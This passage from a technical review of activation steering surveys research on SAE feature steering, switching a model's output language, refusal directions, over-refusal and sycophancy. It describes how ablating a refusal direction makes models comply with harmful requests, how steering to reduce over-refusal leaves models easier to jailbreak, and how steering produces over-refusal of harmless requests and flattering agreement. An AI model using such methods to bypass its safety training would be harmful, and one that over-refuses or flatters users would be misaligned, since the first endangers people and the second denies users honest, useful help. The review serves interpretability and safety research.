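A later open replication did make that comparison. It used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open 32-layer model from Meta, and an SAE feature at layer 15 that was active on text about the Eiffel Tower.

The usable range of strengths was narrow and varied from prompt to prompt. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, but its ideas for starting a business had no clear link to the tower. At 11, the business ideas mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" broke down into repetition. The best single strength was about half the length of a typical activation at that layer. The feature's highest value on its training text was 4.77, so applying Anthropic's multiples would have given strengths of about 25 to 50. Almost anything above 20 produced gibberish in Llama, and it is unclear why much higher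 strengths worked in Claude.

A judge model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three scales: whether it mentioned the tower, followed the instruction, and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. Over 400 instructions, a prompt that told the model to always mention the tower scored 1.67, and steering scored 0.44. The unsteered model scores about zero because it rarely mentions the tower, so the recovered share is about 0.44 / 1.67 = 0.26.

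The steered model's average ratings are 1.03 for the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency, with a harmonic mean of about 1.0. The overall score is much lower because the ratings are combined within each answer before averaging, and many answers that did well on one scale got a zero on another.

Clamping the entry instead of adding its direction increased mentions of the tower without lowering the other two ratings. This may be because other parts of the model respond to the added vector by suppressing the topic, and clamping partly overrides that response, but the replication did not test this. Less random sampling and a penalty for repeating words improved fluency, but these settings only change how the program picks words from the model's probabilities.

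Using more entries helped very little. The replication found 19 entries for the Eiffel Tower across seven layers, and steered with two and then eight of them at once. Fluency and instruction-following improved slightly, while mentions of the tower became slightly less frequent. The entries may have been redundant, or the search for eight good steering strengths may have failed, since the scores it relied on were very noisy.

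### AxBench and the choice of entries

A single landmark could be an unlucky choice, but Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested many concepts in *AXBENCH*, which introduced the three-part scoring described above. They used 500 concepts at each of two layers in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, and took the concepts from the automatic labels of SAE entries. For each concept and method, they tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and tested the best strength on five other instructions. For the prompting condition, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

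| Method | Average overall score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.615 |
| Trained direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 |
| SAE entry | 0.165 |

If the unsteered model scores about zero, SAE entries recovered less than a fifth of what prompting achieved. But the method in the third row also adds a single direction at a single layer. Wu and colleagues trained that direction so that its dot product with an activation would detect the concept and adding it would make example texts about the concept more likely. At layer 10 of the smaller model it scored 0.633, almost the same as LoRA (0.637) and not far below prompting (0.698). The low SAE scores therefore reflect the particular directions used more than a limit on what one direction can do. In the larger model, however, prompting improved to about 1.07, while the trained direction scored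 0.630 at one layer and 0.401 at the other.

A direction that detects a concept well may still be poor for steering. When the researchers used labelled examples to pick the SAE entry that best detected each concept, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. The researchers attributed part of the weak SAE result to the automatic labels, which often describe individual words and miss broader ideas.

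Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, May 2026) replied that steering works much better with well-chosen SAE entries. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE entry, they measured the fraction of a post's tokens on which the entry was active, then found the tag that this fraction predicted best. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and entries that showed little sign of influencing the output, and kept the 50 best matches. Steering Gemma 2 9B with these entries came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums, but it still scored below prompting.

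Jørgensen and Hansen chose different entries and labels from those in AxBench, clamped instead of adding, and used different layers and sparser SAEs. Their checks suggest that the entries and labels mattered most. When they evaluated 100 randomly chosen entries with the original labels, the scores were close to AxBench's, and using sparser SAEs made little difference. They also mention choosing a separate strength for each entry, but Wu and colleagues had done the same for each concept.

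The comparison with LoRA is less favourable to SAE entries than it appears, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts rather than the Stack Exchange topics. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange topics, which suggests that they were easier and that LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The reply shows that AxBench underestimated SAE entries for common, clearly defined topics, but it doesn't show that they match fine-tuning on the same task.

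### Labels and effects

An automatic system usually labels an SAE entry by describing what the texts that activate it most have in common. The label therefore describes when the entry is active, and it may not predict what happens when a researcher adds the entry's direction to the model's activations.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) looked for mismatches in Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers. The first example worked well: a coffee feature at layer 18 was active on coffee-related words in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it at a strength of 2 changed the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

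Other entries behaved less predictably. One at layer 29 had the label "references to coffee" but responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". Subtracting its direction in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin". A tennis entry changed the sport the model named as its favourite from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2. An entry labelled as being about pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, and the example stayed a robin as the strength rose from 2 to 10.

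Ronge and colleagues selected these cases and mostly examined single continuations, so we cannot estimate from them how often labels fail. The tennis example may not depend on what the entry represents, since a small disturbance can switch a model's output from one likely word to another.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested labels more systematically. Researchers usually check a label by steering with one entry at one strength. A steering grid also covers other strengths, combinations of entries, and random directions. One entry in the small model Qwen3-1.7B was most active on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Adding the entry's direction reduced that rate to 34.4% at a strength of 500 and to zero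 at 1,000, although going by the label it should have stayed high. At 500, the model also began to write like a contemplative philosopher.

However, much of the text at 500 was badly damaged. Only 12 of 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and had a reasonably varied vocabulary. A standard detector, which checks for loops and very short answers, flagged none of the 96.

A similar entry in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner evidence. Subtracting its direction at a strength of 200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from its label. But the share in which the model called itself "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100%, an effect the label left out. Damage does not explain this change, because 88.9% of answers remained intact. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then screened 50 entries in Qwen and found no further coherent case, partly because the text had already degraded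 at the strengths that changed the model's style. It is therefore still unknown how common such entries are.

Combining entries can also cause damage that single entries rarely cause. Subtracting three entries at once made Qwen fill parts of recipes and other answers with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+" in 7 of 72 cases. Random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount did so in 6 of 2,400 cases.

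### Effects on other subjects

Steering a feature that affects its intended subject can also change answers on other subjects. Anthropic tested this in October 2024 with 29 features in Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to social bias and politics. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example in which the model completed the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while a feature for awareness of gender bias was steered. Without steering, the model offered completions with both "he" and "she". At a steering strength of 5, it wrote "she answered politely" and added a comment on the number of women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about women in elementary teaching.

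Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on the model's accuracy on medical questions but changed its answers on a test of social bias. Adding the feature for awareness of gender bias increased the overall bias score, although its label might suggest the opposite. A feature for neutrality and impartiality lowered the bias score but also made the model less accurate on the test. Effects on individual kinds of bias, such as age or religion, were sometimes unexpected.

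Prompts also have off-target effects, so such effects do not by themselves count against steering. Durmus describes an experiment in which prompts gave the model a view on abortion before it answered multiple-choice questions about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time after a prompt to generally support abortion rights, 40.85% after a prompt to strongly support them, and 51.45% after a prompt to generally oppose abortion. The difference between general support and general opposition might reflect how the two opinions correlate among people, but the result for strong support does not fit that pattern.

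### Switching the output language

Output language is a better candidate for control by one direction, and it was the behaviour for which a steering vector passed the full SteerCheck audit described above. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, August 2026) studied it in seven models with about 1 to 27 billion parameters, using some 1.32 million generated texts.

To find a direction for English and Chinese at a given layer, Srivastav ran the model on at least 10,000 pairs of translated sentences and recorded the activation at the last token of each. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, supplied 150 candidates. Srivastav kept the one that best separated the two languages. Steering then added

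h' = h + αΔd

where d is the direction and Δ is the average distance between the two languages along it. Setting α to 1 moves an activation by exactly that distance. If English activations average 2 along the direction and Chinese ones average 6, then Δ is 4, and α = 5 adds 20.

Qwen 3.5-2B normally responded to English prompts with almost no Chinese characters. Steering it towards Chinese at layer 18 with α = 5 raised their share to 99.4%, compared with 2.7% for a random direction of the same length. For Chinese prompts, steering towards English reduced the share from 89% to 0.1%, while the random direction left it at 86.6%. Four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters also switched languages completely in both directions at some layer and strength. Steering towards Chinese had a weaker effect in the 27-billion-parameter model, though Srivastav tested only some of its layers.

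The best layer varied with the model, the pair of languages and the direction of the switch. Steering towards English was easier in all eight comparisons that involved English. Across all the layers and strengths searched in Qwen 3.5-9B, for example, 82.5% of the texts steered towards English reached the target language without heavy repetition, compared with 6.6% of those steered towards Chinese. Between Chinese and Spanish, neither direction was consistently easier.

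English may be easier to reach partly because models tend to switch to it when their activations are disturbed. Random directions also pushed some of the larger Qwen models noticeably towards English, and ablation had a similar effect in Qwen 3.5-2B. Srivastav replaced each activation's component along the language direction with the average over both languages, which removes that component's information about which language the text is in. On Chinese prompts, this made little difference in early and middle layers. At the final layer, it reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 17.6%, and the model mostly wrote English. An edit at that layer acts directly on the choice of words because no later layer can respond to it. Earlier layers evidently represent the language in other ways as well, so the direction is sufficient to switch the language but not necessary at most depths.

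### Whether content and fluency survive the switch

A successful switch of language should change only the language of the answer. Srivastav tested this with 200 elementary science questions in English, comparing Qwen 3.5-2B's answers when it was steered towards Chinese to its answers when it was prompted to use Chinese.

| Condition | Reasoning in Chinese | Valid final answer | Correct overall |
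|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Prompt | 70.5% | 99.0% | 85.5% |
| Moderate steering | 98.0% | 87.0% | 80.5% |
| Strong steering | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Judged by language alone, moderate steering has a recovered share of 98.0 / 70.5 = 1.39. It beat the prompt because the prompt was a fairly weak reference. As a side effect, steering left 13% of answers without a valid final choice. The valid choices were right 92.5% of the time, so the model could still answer the questions but was worse at putting its answers in the required form. Overall accuracy did not differ statistically significantly between the prompt and moderate steering.

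Steering the output language can also change the facts in an answer. Given one Chinese prompt, the unsteered model correctly said that Bob Dylan had won the 2016 Nobel Prize in Literature. After steering towards English at layer 18, it said he had never won it. A judge model rated 18 answers that had switched cleanly from Chinese to English: 13 kept the original facts and two contradicted them. Some settings produced answers that mixed languages, such as one that began "La statement you provided contains". In every model that Srivastav searched at full depth, strong steering in the later layers eventually caused repetition or another breakdown.

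SAE entries can also switch a model's output language. In *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026) steered three open models using entries that were more active in one language than in five others. They asked each model to translate an English sentence without naming the target language. On average, 92% of the steered outputs were in the intended language, slightly below the rate for a prompt that named it.

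The steered translations scored much worse than the prompted ones on BLEU, which measures how closely a text matches the wording of a reference translation. For French in Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 22.6 and prompting 44.0. Most of the steered translations were correct, but the model kept writing after finishing them, sometimes adding long strings such as "2.2.2.2". The steering vector was still being added at every token, which apparently made the model worse at stopping at the right point.

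On a harder task, steering controlled the language better than prompting did. Zwirner and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a passage and a question in English and wanted the answer in another language. For Spanish, prompting produced the right language 29% of the time, steering 80%, and the two together 95%. Of the answers in Spanish, 62% were correct with prompting, 55% with steering and 67% with both. These figures are for the best of several entries, which the researchers chose using the same results, so a typical entry would probably do worse.

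## Refusing requests

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. Refusal is the best-known example of a behaviour that seems to depend on a single direction. It is also convenient to study because the unsteered model already refuses harmful requests, which gives researchers a baseline.

### The single-direction claim

The claim comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute a difference-in-means vector at each layer and token position, then kept the vector that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

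Adding this vector at one layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B normally answers a request for three physical benefits of yoga with a list that includes flexibility and less back pain. With the vector added, it declined to answer on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models comply with many harmful requests that they normally refuse.

Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This measures how often a model refuses but not the reason it gives.

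### From "necessary and sufficient" to "a single direction"

Arditi and colleagues conclude from these two results that the direction is both sufficient and necessary for refusal. They therefore argue that a single direction mediates refusal, meaning that a harmful request makes the model refuse by increasing the activation's component along that direction.

The results show that a direction with these effects exists, but not that it is the only one, because each test examines one direction at a time and others might also pass. Two different directions can both be necessary, as a small example shows. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two coordinates of its activation add up to more than 4. A harmful request produces the activation (3, 3) and a harmless one (0, 0). Adding 5 along the first coordinate changes the harmless activation to (5, 0), and the model refuses. Ablating the first coordinate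 changes the harmful activation to (0, 3), and the model answers. The first coordinate therefore passes both tests, as do the second coordinate and every direction between the two.

In their discussion of limitations, Arditi and colleagues describe the work as an "existence proof" and acknowledge that the direction might represent something other than refusal, such as harm or danger.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for further refusal directions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They required that the probability of refusal rise steadily with the steering strength, and that ablating the direction stop refusals of harmful requests without changing the answers to harmless ones. They then used gradient descent to look for whole regions of such directions.

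The regions they found are cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basis directions with coefficients of zero or more, like the quarter-plane between the two coordinates in the example. Negative coefficients are excluded because they would work against refusal. All the models had refusal cones of up to five dimensions, though the least effective directions in a cone became even less effective as its dimension grew. Larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones, possibly because the larger models' residual streams have more room for separate directions.

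A cone could still reflect one underlying mechanism. Later layers can make one direction depend on another even when the two are at right angles. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one refusal direction often weakened another in later layers. They introduced a stricter criterion, representational independence, which requires that ablating either direction leave the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this criterion and still affected refusal much more than random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of them together had a larger effect than ablating one.

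Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms produce refusal. However, the two-coordinate example would give much the same results, even though the model in it makes a single decision by adding the coordinates up. Its coordinates don't influence each other, and ablating both lowers the total further than ablating one. Independent directions are therefore good evidence that refusal has several inputs, but those inputs may all feed one decision. The search also favoured directions with similar effects, because it trained all of them towards the same target answers, which the researchers had produced by steering with the difference-in-means direction.

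*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) gives more direct evidence that different vectors act through largely the same connections in a model. The researchers obtained refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B by difference-in-means and by two kinds of training. The vectors' pairwise cosine similarities were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, the researchers identified which connections between later parts of the model carried its effect. About a tenth of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect, and the sets for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A set found for one vector also worked for the others, while a random set twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

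Cheng and colleagues also kept most of a vector's effect after setting 85–96% of its entries to zero. Vectors found by different methods had some important entries in common. Two vectors can therefore point in quite different directions overall and still share the part that later layers respond to.

### How many directions refusal needs

The number of directions that work is different from the number needed for steering. In the two-coordinate example, infinitely many directions control refusal, but any one of them is enough. In October 2026, Wang, Miehling and colleagues proposed a measure of the second number in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably control it. Using more directions, up to that number, should improve control or at least not weaken it, and using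 more than that should bring little further gain. Both conditions apply whether the directions are added or ablated, and an answer counts as a success only if it is coherent.

Experiments on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B compared two kinds of refusal, using one, two, three and five directions. Safety refusal is the ordinary response to a harmful request. General refusal occurs when a model is instructed to decline everything, including a question about nuclear fusion. The directions for safety refusal came from 200 comparisons between harmful and harmless requests. Those for general refusal came from 200 pairs of answers to harmless questions, each consisting of a refusal and a helpful answer.

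Safety refusal was one-dimensional in both models, in that a single direction gave nearly all the available control. In Qwen, ablating three or five directions began to make the text incoherent. The researchers extracted directions by three statistical methods (clustering and two ways of finding the main patterns of variation). All three gave effective control in Qwen, and two did in Llama. So one direction is enough, but more than one direction works. This result is compatible with refusal cones, since a five-dimensional cone is a range of alternative directions and steering needs only one of them.

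Even five directions were not enough to control general refusal. In Llama, adding more than about three directions gave no further benefit, and ablating them had little effect. In Qwen, ablation changed how often the model refused but damaged its text. Ablating the safety directions also had little effect on general refusal.

It is less clear that general refusal needs more than five directions. The five directions from each method failed, but another five might have worked. It was also harder for ablation to work here, because the instruction to refuse everything remained in the prompt and the model could draw on it again at every token. Wang and colleagues tested only two fairly small models, with 50 prompts in each condition.

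### Eleven kinds of non-compliance

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety or an instruction to refuse. They may lack an ability, such as listening to an audio file, or the request may be missing the text it refers to. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, February 2026) compares 11 categories of non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six concern safety or content policy: general harmful requests, a second set of safety concerns, hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics, and professional advice that the model isn't qualified to give. Another four are requests that treat the model as human, exceed its abilities, are incomplete, or are too ambiguous to answer. The eleventh category comes from XSTest, a test of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests).

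For each category, they computed a difference-in-means direction from 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and 32 harmless prompts. Directions from different samples of the same category were almost identical, with average cosine similarities of about 0.97 or higher. Between categories, similarities in Gemma were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but ranged from −0.06 for incomplete requests and XSTest to 0.92 for hate speech and crime. The safety categories formed one cluster, and requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond the model's abilities formed another.

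A cosine similarity of 0.5 between two directions is weaker evidence of a common refusal component than it looks. Ten of the 11 directions start from roughly the same average activation, because their harmless prompts came from the same pool. If the averages for two categories are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three form an equilateral triangle and the two directions have a cosine similarity of exactly 0.5. This holds even if the categories have nothing in common except not being harmless.

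Joad and colleagues steered each model along each direction and tested it on 100 requests that it should refuse and 100 that it should answer. The table gives some of the results for Gemma. Each cell shows the percentage refused of the requests it should refuse, then the percentage refused of those it should answer, which is the over-refusal rate.

| Source of the direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
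|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Professional advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Treating the model as human | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 89 / 22 | 91 / 38 | 95 / 69 | 99 / 96 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

At a strength of 100, almost every direction makes the model refuse nearly everything, so intermediate strengths are more informative. At a strength of 30, the direction for professional advice produces over-refusal in 82% of cases, and the direction for incomplete requests does so in 38%. This difference is largely due to the strength each direction needs to have the same effect. For example, the crime direction reaches 66% over-refusal at a strength of 30, and the direction for treating the model as human reaches it at 60. At those strengths,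 the model refuses 98% and 100% of the requests it should refuse, respectively, so the trade-off between refusal and over-refusal is nearly the same for these two directions.

The researchers chose the test requests so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group. Over-refusal was well below half at a steering strength of 10, and the reason is unclear, so comparing steered results with each other is safer than comparing them with the unsteered model.

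### Whether the model refuses and what reason it gives

The reasons the steered models gave differed much more between directions. When asked about stealing money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for treating it as human replied that it was an AI and could not act in the physical world. With the direction for incomplete requests, it failed to understand the question and asked for more context. With the direction for professional advice, it called the theft illegal and added that it was not a lawyer.

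Joad and colleagues measured this difference with 25 prompts per direction and a judge model that sorted the refusals by type. In Gemma, steering with the directions for treating the model as human and for requests beyond its abilities produced refusals that all cited the model's limitations. With the directions for general harmful requests, inappropriate topics and professional advice, all the refusals cited safety. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the refusals cited an unclear request. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In Llama, the direction for treating the model as human most often produced refusals that cited safety (48%). In Qwen, 60% of the answers produced with the direction for incomplete requests were not refusals, even though the unsteered model refused the same prompts.

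The reason a model gives for refusing might depend only on the topics of the prompts used to build each direction. To test this, the researchers rewrote prompts to keep their subject but invite a different kind of refusal, then rebuilt the directions. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited its limitations rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The other five rewrites had little or no effect. For example, when they rewrote prompts about the model's limitations as safety prompts, refusals that cited safety rose only from 26 to between 30 and 33. This is modest evidence that a direction can represent a reason for refusing separately from a topic.

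Steering along one direction can set whether a model refuses, but it does not reproduce the range of reasons a model normally gives. An unsteered model gives a safety reason when a request is dangerous and asks for the missing text when a request is incomplete. A steered model tends to give the reason associated with the direction, whether or not it fits the request. In Gemma, steering along a single direction can match the normal refusal rate, but the refusals all give the same kind of reason.

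Steering also makes refusal depend much less on the request. A constant vector is the same for every request, so only the model's own processing can distinguish a request about bombs from one about baking. In the two-coordinate example, adding 2 to one coordinate has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 4 to 2. As steering increases, the model first begins refusing requests that were already close to the threshold, and eventually it refuses everything. If real refusal vectors mostly shift a threshold, that would explain why different directions give nearly the same trade-off.

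The experiments by Cheng and colleagues fit this explanation. When they held attention at its unsteered pattern, so that the model drew on the same earlier tokens, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance on average across three models. The vector therefore works mostly without changing which parts of the request the model uses. In contrast, the conditional effect of the trigger vector described earlier depended on changing attention.

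### What the categories share

Ablation shows that the categories are not fully interchangeable. Ablating a safety direction reduced refusal to nearly zero in most of the safety categories, but about 30% to 50% of refusals remained in most of the non-safety categories. Exceptions included incomplete requests, for which only 11% remained in Llama and 15% in Qwen. The test prompts were ones that Gemma refused, so the other two models may not have refused all of them even before ablation. Something besides the safety direction must support many of the remaining refusals.

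Adding any one of the 11 directions could be sufficient to make Gemma refuse, but no single direction was necessary for most of its refusals, since ablating any one stopped at most 14% of them. The two-coordinate model behaves this way if a harmful request produces (5, 5) instead of (3, 3), because removing either coordinate leaves 5, still above the threshold. A direction computed from all the categories together suppressed refusal much more broadly, which suggests that the 11 directions share a component.

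Joad and colleagues looked for this component with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma and Llama. For each category, they ranked SAE entries by how much more often they were active on correctly refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered. Steering with the average of the top ten entries gave a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. In Gemma, they then compared the top 1,000 entries for each category, out of 16,384 at each of three layers. Any two categories had 731 to 977 of these entries in common.

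The researchers describe the result as a shared core of refusal features plus a tail of features for particular subjects and styles. The tail includes features for requests to transcribe audio, anonymous threats and exact predictions of the future. Even the core features do not have fixed meanings. One received the label "Commissioned public-harm communications" when the researchers used prompts from all the datasets, but "Unsupported modality request" when they used only requests beyond the model's abilities.

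The overlap probably overstates the size of the core. Each list has 1,000 entries, compared with the ten used for steering, and many of them may have little to do with refusal. Joad and colleagues also report that at least 878 entries appear in all 11 lists at every layer, which cannot be right if some pairs of lists share only 731. The steering results are better evidence of a common component than the exact count is.

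### Judging harm and declining to help

A difference-in-means vector computed from harmful and harmless requests could represent either the harm in a request or the model's decision to refuse it, since the two usually occur together. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated them by including harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

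Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model accepted resembled one that it refused. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by the model's response, so an accepted harmful request resembled an accepted harmless one. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

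Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. For a request to make a cake, a model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Zhao and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

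One reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that they had designed the test so that the two directions would push towards opposite words, and that the refusal direction may work fairly shallowly, by making words of refusal more likely. Their example of a request to make a bomb supports this interpretation. The model normally answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No", which would mean that a bomb could not cause harm. The test is good evidence that the two directions have different effects, but weaker evidence that the model's judgement of harm stays the same, because a push towards "No" could hide a change in that judgement.

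*HARC* (2026), a method for training models to refuse more reliably, supports the distinction between harmfulness and refusal. It also treats them as separable directions, and uses fine-tuning to tie them together. But a result from Joad and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the groupings that Zhao and colleagues found. Joad and colleagues computed a direction in Gemma, at a token after the instruction, by comparing harmless requests that the model refused by mistake with harmless requests that it answered. This direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the usual one, which comes from comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. If the usual direction represented only refusal, the two should be similar. In Gemma, the usual direction may reflect the harm in the requests more than the decision to refuse them. The disagreement could come from the choice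 of model or token, and it means that the name "refusal direction" is a better description of what a vector does than of what it represents.

In either case, steering can make the model refuse without detecting anything harmful in the request, the step that normally comes before a refusal. The model may still give a safety reason, as Gemma did when it refused a request about yoga.

### Reducing over-refusal

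Developers may want to steer the other way, so that a model stops refusing harmless requests but still refuses harmful ones. This is a demanding test of specificity because the two kinds of refusal are closely related. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play because the request resembles one about weapons.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) divide specificity into three parts. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviour, here the refusal of plainly harmful requests. Robust specificity means that it also keeps this related behaviour in less familiar conditions. They tested robust specificity with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

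They tried five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, every method took the refusal of harmful requests into account when computing its vector. The results for difference-in-means are typical:

| Model | Answers to harmless requests that sound harmful | Safe answers to plainly harmful requests | Safe answers to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
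| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The first two columns show that steering had its intended effect in most cases. Scores for general knowledge, mathematics and fluency also changed little for most methods. Only the last column shows that steering made the models much easier to jailbreak. All five methods lowered safety under jailbreaks in all four models, and the methods that reduced over-refusal most tended to lower safety most.

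Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in the models' activations and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak attached produced activations much closer to those of harmless requests than plainly harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also affects disguised harmful ones. A shift in the refusal threshold would have this effect, because the model would still refuse plainly harmful requests, which are far above the threshold, but might answer disguised ones.

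The experiment compares the steered model only with the unsteered one. Fine-tuning that reduced over-refusal by the same amount might weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks just as much. If so, the side effect would come from reducing over-refusal rather than from using a single direction to do it.

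## Sycophancy: agreement and praise

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy or honesty. Unlike the kinds of refusal in the last section, which all end with the model declining to help, the behaviours called sycophancy don't share an outcome. A model may endorse a false claim, flatter the person who made it, or drop a correct answer when the user objects. Benchmarks that cover many traits often give sycophancy a single score, so a vector that lowers the score may have changed only one of these behaviours.

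### Separating agreement from praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three behaviours. Suppose a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks what the model thinks. If the model also says 5, it is repeating a false claim, which is sycophantic agreement. If the user correctly says 6 and the model agrees, this is genuine agreement. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated praise of the user, such as "You are brilliant", and it can accompany either answer.

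The researchers used nine datasets, one of arithmetic problems and eight of simple factual statements about topics such as cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. They independently varied whether the user's claim was correct and whether the response contained praise. No fact settles whether praise is deserved, so they introduced the user as a mathematics professor at Caltech, who would hardly deserve to be called brilliant for subtracting 12 from 18.

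A model that would answer 5 to 18 − 12 on its own isn't being sycophantic when it agrees with someone who says 5. The researchers therefore kept only questions that the model could answer correctly when nobody had expressed a view. It had to give the correct answer at least 2.7 times the probability of any alternative and produce it in at least 80% of 50 samples.

For each behaviour, the researchers computed a difference-in-means vector, using all the other examples as the comparison. They took activations from the end of the response, after the answer and any praise. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were nearly identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25 and partly recovered from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both, with a similarity below 0.2 at every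 layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

A simplified example shows how two directions can coincide in early layers and separate in later ones. Let the first coordinate of an activation be 1 if the model agrees with the user and 0 if it disagrees, and let the second be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Sycophantic agreement is then (1, 1), genuine agreement (1, 0), correct disagreement (0, 0) and incorrect disagreement (0, 1). With equal numbers of each, the vector for sycophantic agreement is (1, 1) minus the average of the other three, which gives (2/3, 2/3). The vector for genuine agreement is (2/3, −2/3), at right angles to the first. If early layers represent only the first coordinate, both vectors become (2/3, 0) and their similarity is 1. This matches the real early layers, where activations distinguished agreement from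 disagreement but mostly did not distinguish sycophantic from genuine agreement.

### Steering each behaviour on its own

Vennemeyer and colleagues then added or subtracted each vector, one layer at a time. The table shows the average change over all layers, in percentage points. Each cell gives the change in the target behaviour, then the largest change in either of the other two.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
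|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

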